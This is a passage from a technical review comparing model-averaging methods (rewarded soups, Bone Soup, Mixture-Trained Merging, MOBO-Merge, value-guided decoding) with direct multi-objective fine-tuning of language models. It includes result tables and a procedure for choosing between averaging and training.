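Another alternative to averaging is to train a single model that responds to different preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods. Rewards-in-Context puts rewards in the prompt during supervised fine-tuning, and Conditional Language Policy feeds the reward weights into the network's attention layers. Personalized Soups, a merging method from 2023, works with binary preferences, so it is less informative about intermediate trade-offs.

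Xie and colleagues compared plain averaging with Rewards-in-Context on LLaMA-2-7B. Averaging had the larger hypervolume on helpfulness and harmlessness (1.06 against 0.45) and on helpfulness and humour (1.12 against 0.66). On Reddit summaries, Rewards-in-Context had the larger hypervolume (1.23 against 0.61), and its models were in a different region of the plot. All eleven averaged models were undominated on each task, compared with only six to eight of the Rewards-in-Context models, depending on the task.

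Karouzos and Aletras tested a version of Conditional Language Policy that puts the weights in the prompt. It had the highest hypervolume of the baselines, 0.776, on helpfulness and harmlessness with the 9-billion-parameter model, and it needed only one training run. But its average helpfulness varied by only 0.30 points across all eleven settings, so it gave the user little control over the trade-off.

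### The results side by side

The table compares plain averages with models trained on combined rewards or mixed data. Where a row gives two figures, the first is for the averages.

| Study | Model | Objectives | Baseline | Measure | Verdict on averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rame and colleagues | Diffusion model, 2.2 billion parameters | Two aesthetic scores | Weighted sums | Position of the front | Ahead |
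| Rame and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Completeness, faithfulness (Reddit) | Weighted sums | Uncovered area, 1.176 and 1.186 | Equal |
| Rame and colleagues | Captioning network | BLEU1, ROUGE | Weighted sums | Uncovered area, 0.140 for both | Equal |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Maths, code, instructions | Mixed data | Mean score, 34.1 and 33.4 | Equal on average |
| Rame and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Completeness, faithfulness (news) | Weighted sums | Uncovered area, 0.367 and 0.340 | Behind |
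| Rame and colleagues | Simulated humanoid | Speed, effort | One equal-weight model | Position of the front | Slightly behind |
| Shi and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Harmlessness, humour | Weighted sums | Position of the front | Behind |
| Shi and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | Better answers, safer answers | MODPO | Position of the front | Behind |
| Xie and colleagues | T5-large | Factuality, relevance, completeness | Weighted sums | Position of the front | Dominated |
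| Kim and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Direct answers, long reasoning | Mixed data | Gap in response length | Far behind |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Qwen3.6-27B | Correct answers, obeying instructions | Five GDPO models | Hypervolume, below 0.830 and 0.830 | Behind |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Qwen3.5-9B | Correct answers, obeying instructions | Five GRPO models | Hypervolume, below 0.695 and 0.695 | Behind |
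| Karouzos and Aletras | Qwen3.6-27B | Keeping wording, hiding clues | Five GRPO models | Hypervolume, below 0.441 and 0.441 | Behind |
| Xie and colleagues | T5-large | Pairs of the three objectives above | Weighted sums, 2 or 3 points | Hypervolume | Unclear |

Averaging does worse than separate training in most rows, and its only clear win is in image generation. But the rows aren't independent, and counting them would give too much weight to the studies with the most tests. Most of the research teams were also proposing methods that compete with plain averaging, so they had little reason to tune the averages. Rame and colleagues had the opposite incentive and report more ties.

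### Why the results differ

Conflict between the objectives explains only part of the pattern. Averaging did well when the rewards overlapped, as with the word-overlap scores in captioning, and badly when one model had to be both brief and long-winded. But Rame and colleagues used the same kinds of reward on news and on Reddit, and averaging fell behind only on news.

A short calculation shows how conflict combines with the length of training. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two rewards at the starting model θ, H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives, and η the step size. After one plain gradient step, the specialists are at θ + ηg₁ and θ + ηg₂. Their midpoint is θ + η(g₁ + g₂)/2, exactly where one step on the equally weighted sum would lead. From the second step on, each specialist measures its gradient at its own position. After n steps, the midpoint differs from the jointly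 trained model by about

n(n − 1)/2 · ¼η² (H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂)

The difference is zero if the two gradients are equal or the two rewards have the same curvature. Otherwise it usually grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The formula holds only while the specialists stay close to their starting weights. Language models also usually train with adaptive step sizes, which make even the one-step result approximate.

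Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, also connect joint training with rewarded soups, treating them as the two ends of one procedure that averages the specialists every m steps. Setting m = 1 gives joint training, and averaging once at the end gives a rewarded soup. For losses that are strongly convex in the parameters, they bound how far the final model falls short of the best one.

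The bound contains a term proportional to (m − 1)², which disappears for joint training. For a rewarded soup, this term grows with the length of the run, making the bound too loose to be useful. Ghari and colleagues also include a term for conflict between the objectives, but it appears in the bound for joint training too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that conflict harms averaging more than it harms joint training, and a language model's loss is not convex anyway.

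How far training moves the models from their starting weights could explain some of the results but not others. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures they observed to this distance, and the studies behind *Decouple Searching from Training* found merging reliable when the updates were small. But Karouzos and Aletras trained for only 500 updates with small steps, and their averaged models still fell behind on the maths task.

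The number of objectives probably also matters. If the specialists' updates are perpendicular and equally long, an equal average of three specialists is only 58% as far from the starting model as each specialist is, and an average of five only 45%. In Xie and colleagues' test with three objectives, the averages were dominated. Rame and colleagues, however, averaged five captioning specialists and improved on the starting model on every measure except the one the starting model had already been trained on. They compared that average with the starting model and the specialists, but not with a model trained on all five rewards together.

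The quality of the baseline may explain the results of these comparisons as much as any property of averaging. A weighted-sum model with too little training is easy to match, and a front of two or three points has a small hypervolume even if the points are good. The strongest evidence against averaging comes from comparisons where it lost even though the baseline had these weaknesses, such as the maths task on the 27-billion-parameter model.

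A developer who already has two specialists can check whether averaging falls short by training one more model at w = 0.5, from the same starting point and with the same budget as each specialist. A gap is most likely to appear in the middle because the two methods share the models at the ends. If the new model beats all the nearby averages on both rewards by more than the scores vary between seeds, averaging is losing reward that further training could recover. If the new model lands on the averaged curve, the result is weaker evidence that averaging loses nothing, because both could fall short of the true front.

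## Improving the range of averaged models

When plain averages perform worse than separately trained models, a developer can try to close the gap without training a model for every trade-off. They can average different models, use more than one coefficient, or correct the averaged model's output during generation.

### Averaging models trained on mixed rewards

In *Bone Soups*, Xie and colleagues replace the specialists with backbone models, each trained on a weighted sum that favours one reward. With two rewards, the first backbone model has weight b on r₁ and 1 − b on r₂, and the second has the reverse. (The paper writes β for b, but β is the strength of the KL penalty here.) The method, called Bone Soup, has three steps:

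1. Train briefly with b = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, using a fifth of the normal number of steps, and keep the value whose averages have the largest hypervolume.
2. Train one backbone model per reward in full.
3. For a requested reward weight w, choose λ so that averaging the two reward mixtures gives exactly w. This means λb + (1 − λ)(1 − b) = w, so λ = (w + b − 1) / (2b − 1).

With more rewards, the developer puts each backbone model's reward weights in a column of a matrix B and computes λ = B⁻¹w.

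As w changes, the models that maximise the weighted sum usually trace a curve through parameter space from one specialist to the other. Plain averaging follows the straight line between the ends of that curve, while Bone Soup follows a line through two points nearer the middle, the backbone models, and so stays closer to the middle of the curve. In the earlier quadratic example, b = 0.6 puts the backbone models at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). The best model for equal weights is at (2, −0.6). The midpoint of the backbone models is about (2, −0.58), while the midpoint of the specialists is (2, 0).

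The method can give poor results at the ends of the front, where it extrapolates beyond the backbone models. With b = 0.6, λ is between 0 and 1 only when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Outside that range, one coefficient is negative. At w = 1, the method takes three times the first backbone model minus twice the second, which gives rewards of (1, 0.06), compared with (1, 1) for the first specialist. At w = 0, it gives (3, −1.23), which is worse than the second specialist on both rewards.

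The table shows how far each version falls short of the best possible weighted total in this example:

| Models averaged | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, λ = w | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Backbone models, b = 0.8 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Backbone models, b = 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.87 |

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, proves a related result. It assumes that each reward falls off equally fast in every direction from its peak, but that the two rewards fall off at different rates. Under these assumptions, Bone Soup beats plain averaging with λ = w whenever w is within ½√(2b² − 2b + 1) of 0.5. For b = 0.6, that range is about 0.14 to 0.86, and the theorem doesn't cover values of w closer to 0 or 1.

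The theorem's assumptions limit its usefulness. They make the two matrices of second derivatives proportional, so by the result of Toure and colleagues, plain averages already cover the entire front. In this case, Bone Soup only gets closer to the trade-off the user requested, and a developer could do the same by searching over λ.

### Bone Soup on language models

The language-model results favour Bone Soup over plain averaging on all six pairs of objectives. The table gives the hypervolumes:

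| Model | Objectives | Plain averages | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Faithfulness and preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| T5-large | Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| T5-large | Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T5-large | Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

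Bone Soup never had more points on its front than plain averaging, so these gains can't come from having more points. Xie and colleagues also repeated the comparison on T5-large with different random seeds, and Bone Soup consistently did better.

But the methods differ in more than their reward mixtures. After averaging, Bone Soup moves each model further from the starting model, by another 10% to 50% of the distance between them. This step improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness. Xie and colleagues describe it only for Bone Soup, but it might have improved plain averages too.

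The specialists were also poorly trained in at least one case. On T5-large, the model trained only for factuality drifted quickly from the reference model, and its training stopped early. Models trained on mixed rewards ended up more factual, even though factuality had less weight in their training. This may be why Bone Soup's extrapolated models beat the specialists at the ends of the front, unlike in the quadratic example. Bone Soup might well lose there if the specialists were better trained.

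For two rewards, the short runs that choose b add up to 1.2 full runs, so the method needs about 60% more training than plain averaging. A developer could probably skip these short runs, because Xie and colleagues tried eight randomly constructed mixture matrices on T5-large and all of them beat plain averaging. One tied on average rank with fixing b at 0.7. The formula for λ matters more than the choice of b. When they used the backbone models but set λ = w, the front for factuality and completeness was worse than that of plain averaging.

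Bone Soup trains its backbone models to maximise weighted sums, so it isn't a way to find unsupported points. In the one-parameter example with rewards θ² and (1 − θ)², training with b = 0.6 returns the same two specialists, θ = 1 and θ = 0. The averages between them still pass through the unsupported points, but plain averaging already does that.

### Alternating between training and merging

Mixture-Trained Merging, by Kim and colleagues, also changes the models being averaged, but it chooses their training data by testing averages. It is for supervised fine-tuning on several skills. Each round has four steps:

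1. Train one model per skill from a shared starting model. In the first round, each model sees only its own skill's data.
2. Test many averages of these models on every skill.
3. Make the best overall average the starting model for the next round.
4. For each skill, find the average that does best on it without falling below a floor on the others. Use that average's coefficients to set the next data mixture.

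If the best average for maths after the first round had coefficients of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the next maths model would train on 70% maths, 20% code and 10% instruction data. Step 4 relies on an approximation from earlier work, that averaging models gives roughly the same result as training on a mixture of their data. Step 3 brings the models back together before they drift too far apart to average.

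Kim and colleagues tested the main idea with fixed mixtures of 70% and 30%. Averages of models trained on these mixtures did well on both maths and code over a wide range of λ, unlike averages of the maths and code specialists. Mixed training also kept short direct answers distinct from long reasoning.

The full method had the highest mean score of the methods Kim and colleagues compared on both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. It used 70% and 75% as much training as the specialists, respectively, not counting the tests of averaged models. In a smaller test, they applied the mixtures and coefficients found for Qwen3-4B to Qwen2.5-0.5B without a new search. The resulting model had a mean score of 37.5, against 34.1 for an equal average of specialists. It scored higher on code (34.7 against 27.8) and instruction following (45.9 against 37.7) but lower on maths (32.0 against 37.0), so neither model dominates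 the other.

The method returns only one model. A developer could get a range by keeping the last round's models and varying λ between them, but the range might be narrow. Accuracy changed less with λ after mixed training, which is good for skills that can coexist. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it could leave the user with little control over the trade-off.

Whether the method could select an unsupported trade-off depends partly on how step 3 defines "best overall". Kim and colleagues use the highest mean score, but their appendix also describes a score that prioritises the weakest skill. Selecting by that score can yield a balanced averaged model even when more lopsided ones have a higher mean. With either score, training on a data mixture minimises a weighted sum of losses, so the training itself does not target unsupported points.

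### Using more than one coefficient

A developer can also keep the specialists and give different parts of the network different coefficients. In the quadratic example, using λ = 0.5 for x and λ = 0.2 for y gives (2, −0.6), the best model when the objectives are weighted equally, which no single λ reaches. With two coefficients, the averages fill the rectangle that has the specialists at opposite corners, instead of just its diagonal.

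More coefficients can't change a parameter that has the same value in both specialists. In the earlier example with a second parameter φ, both specialists have φ = 0, so every average between them keeps φ = 0 and the resulting penalty. Separate coefficients also help only if the parameters that need different values of λ are in different blocks.

*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* tests this approach with four equal blocks of layers. Its method, MOBO-Merge, uses the coefficients tested so far to predict each benchmark score and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests the coefficients with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, updates its predictions, and repeats this 100 times. The search used 30% of each benchmark's questions, and the table gives the hypervolume on the other 70%, averaged over ten runs. The scales differ between rows.

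| Models averaged | One set of coefficients, guided search | Four blocks, guided search | Four blocks, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instructions and maths | 0.0659 | 0.0737 | 0.0677 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions, maths and code | 0.0131 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions and maths | 0.1036 | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions, maths and code | 0.0430 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

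Four blocks did better than one in every row when the search was guided, although the gain for Llama with two skills was only 2%. With random search, four blocks did worse on Llama than a single set of coefficients. Because all four blocks can share the same λ, the best four-block average can't score lower on the search questions than the best one-block average, but the extra freedom helps only if the search finds good settings.

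For a single λ, guided search performs about as well as random search. Random search was slightly better on Qwen with two skills (0.0664 against 0.0659) and slightly worse on Llama (0.1017 against 0.1036). Guided search also had a small advantage because it tested 4 to 18 initial settings before its 100 steps, while random search tested 100 settings in total.

The paper also tests TIES, a merging method that drops the smallest parameter changes and averages only those that agree in sign. Guided TIES had the highest hypervolume in every row except the last. In that row, TIES with random search reached a hypervolume of only 0.0055.

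Testing one average of two Qwen models took about four minutes on a single graphics card, so 104 tests take about seven hours. Lee and colleagues needed 9.3 hours, not much longer, to train a model on a weighted sum, although the hardware and models differ. A developer who can train may learn more from one new model than from 100 more averages. The search is more attractive for someone merging downloaded models without the data to train them further.

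Like other hypervolume methods, MOBO-Merge can select unsupported points, but only from the models that averaging can produce. The experiments compare it with random search, not with separately trained models, so they don't show whether the extra coefficients closed the gap to direct training or whether any selected model was in a non-convex region of the full front.

### Correcting the averaged model as it writes

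The method in *Merge and Guide* keeps an averaged model but adjusts its choice of each token. In the first stage, Bone Soup produces a base model for the requested trade-off. The second stage uses value models, which estimate how much reward the finished response will earn after each possible next token. Xie and colleagues train one value model per reward and average their parameters using the requested reward weights. For each possible token y, they then compute

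π(y) · exp( c · V(y) )

and choose the token with the highest result. Here π is the base model, V is the averaged value model and c sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are 1 and 1.5. With c = 1 the results are 1.63 and 1.79, so the second token wins.

The value model can be a separate network trained to predict rewards. Alternatively, the developer can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning and treat the tokens that became more likely as valuable. This avoids training a value network but requires ordinary specialists as well as backbone models.

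The correction adds computation to each response because the base model and a value model both run for each token. With LLaMA-2-7B for both, this roughly doubles the computation and the memory for parameters. The version that compares models before and after reinforcement learning runs three networks. Averaging the value models keeps computation and memory from growing with the number of rewards. On helpfulness and harmlessness, averaging reduced the hypervolume by only 1.9% compared with running the value models separately.

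With separate value models, the correction increased Bone Soup's hypervolume by 4.4% on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 15.8% on helpfulness and humour. The 4.4% gain may not justify doubling the computation for every response. On Reddit summaries, the best version used averaged value models and gained 4.2%. Correcting a single fixed model instead of a Bone Soup model worked badly on summaries, and the results stayed in a small part of the range at every correction strength.

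The formula has the same form as the optimum for a weighted sum with a KL penalty, so the correction also favours supported points. In the running example with equal weights, A, B and C have values 5, 4 and 5, so a stronger correction makes B less likely relative to both A and C.

### Deciding when to average and when to train

The following procedure assumes that the developer can train models and has held-out prompts for testing them.

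1. Count the trade-offs the product needs. If it needs only two fixed settings, train a model for each. This takes the same two runs as training two specialists, and neither model depends on averaging.
2. If it needs more settings, or users will choose their own, train the specialists and test eleven values of λ. Where only average scores matter and both specialists can be deployed, reject any average that a random choice between them would beat.
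3. Train one more model at w = 0.5, or at the trade-off that matters most. Plain averaging is enough if this model doesn't beat the nearby averages by more than the variation between seeds, and if the averages have no large gap or sudden change in the range users need.
4. If the new model is clearly better, keep it and average it with each specialist in turn. Then test the middle of each half in the same way, and add another model only where the averages still fall short.
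5. Train directly for any trade-off where the averages mix two kinds of response, fail a requirement that every response has to meet, or can't switch behaviour on request. A weighted sum is suitable if the target is supported. Otherwise use Chebyshev scalarization or a floor with an augmented Lagrangian.

In the quadratic example, step 4 means adding the model at (2, −0.6). Halfway between it and the first specialist is (1.5, 0.2), which scores −0.89 on r₁ and −8.01 on r₂. At that r₁, the best possible r₂ is −7.77, and the plain average scores −8.88. The extra model therefore closes over three quarters of the gap there and, unlike Bone Soup, keeps both ends of the front. Covering the whole range then takes three training runs, compared with eleven in the sweep by Lee and colleagues.

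The added model can be an unsupported one from step 5. Averaging then starts from a point in the non-convex region, but averages close to that point may still be dominated, so the developer has to test them like any others.
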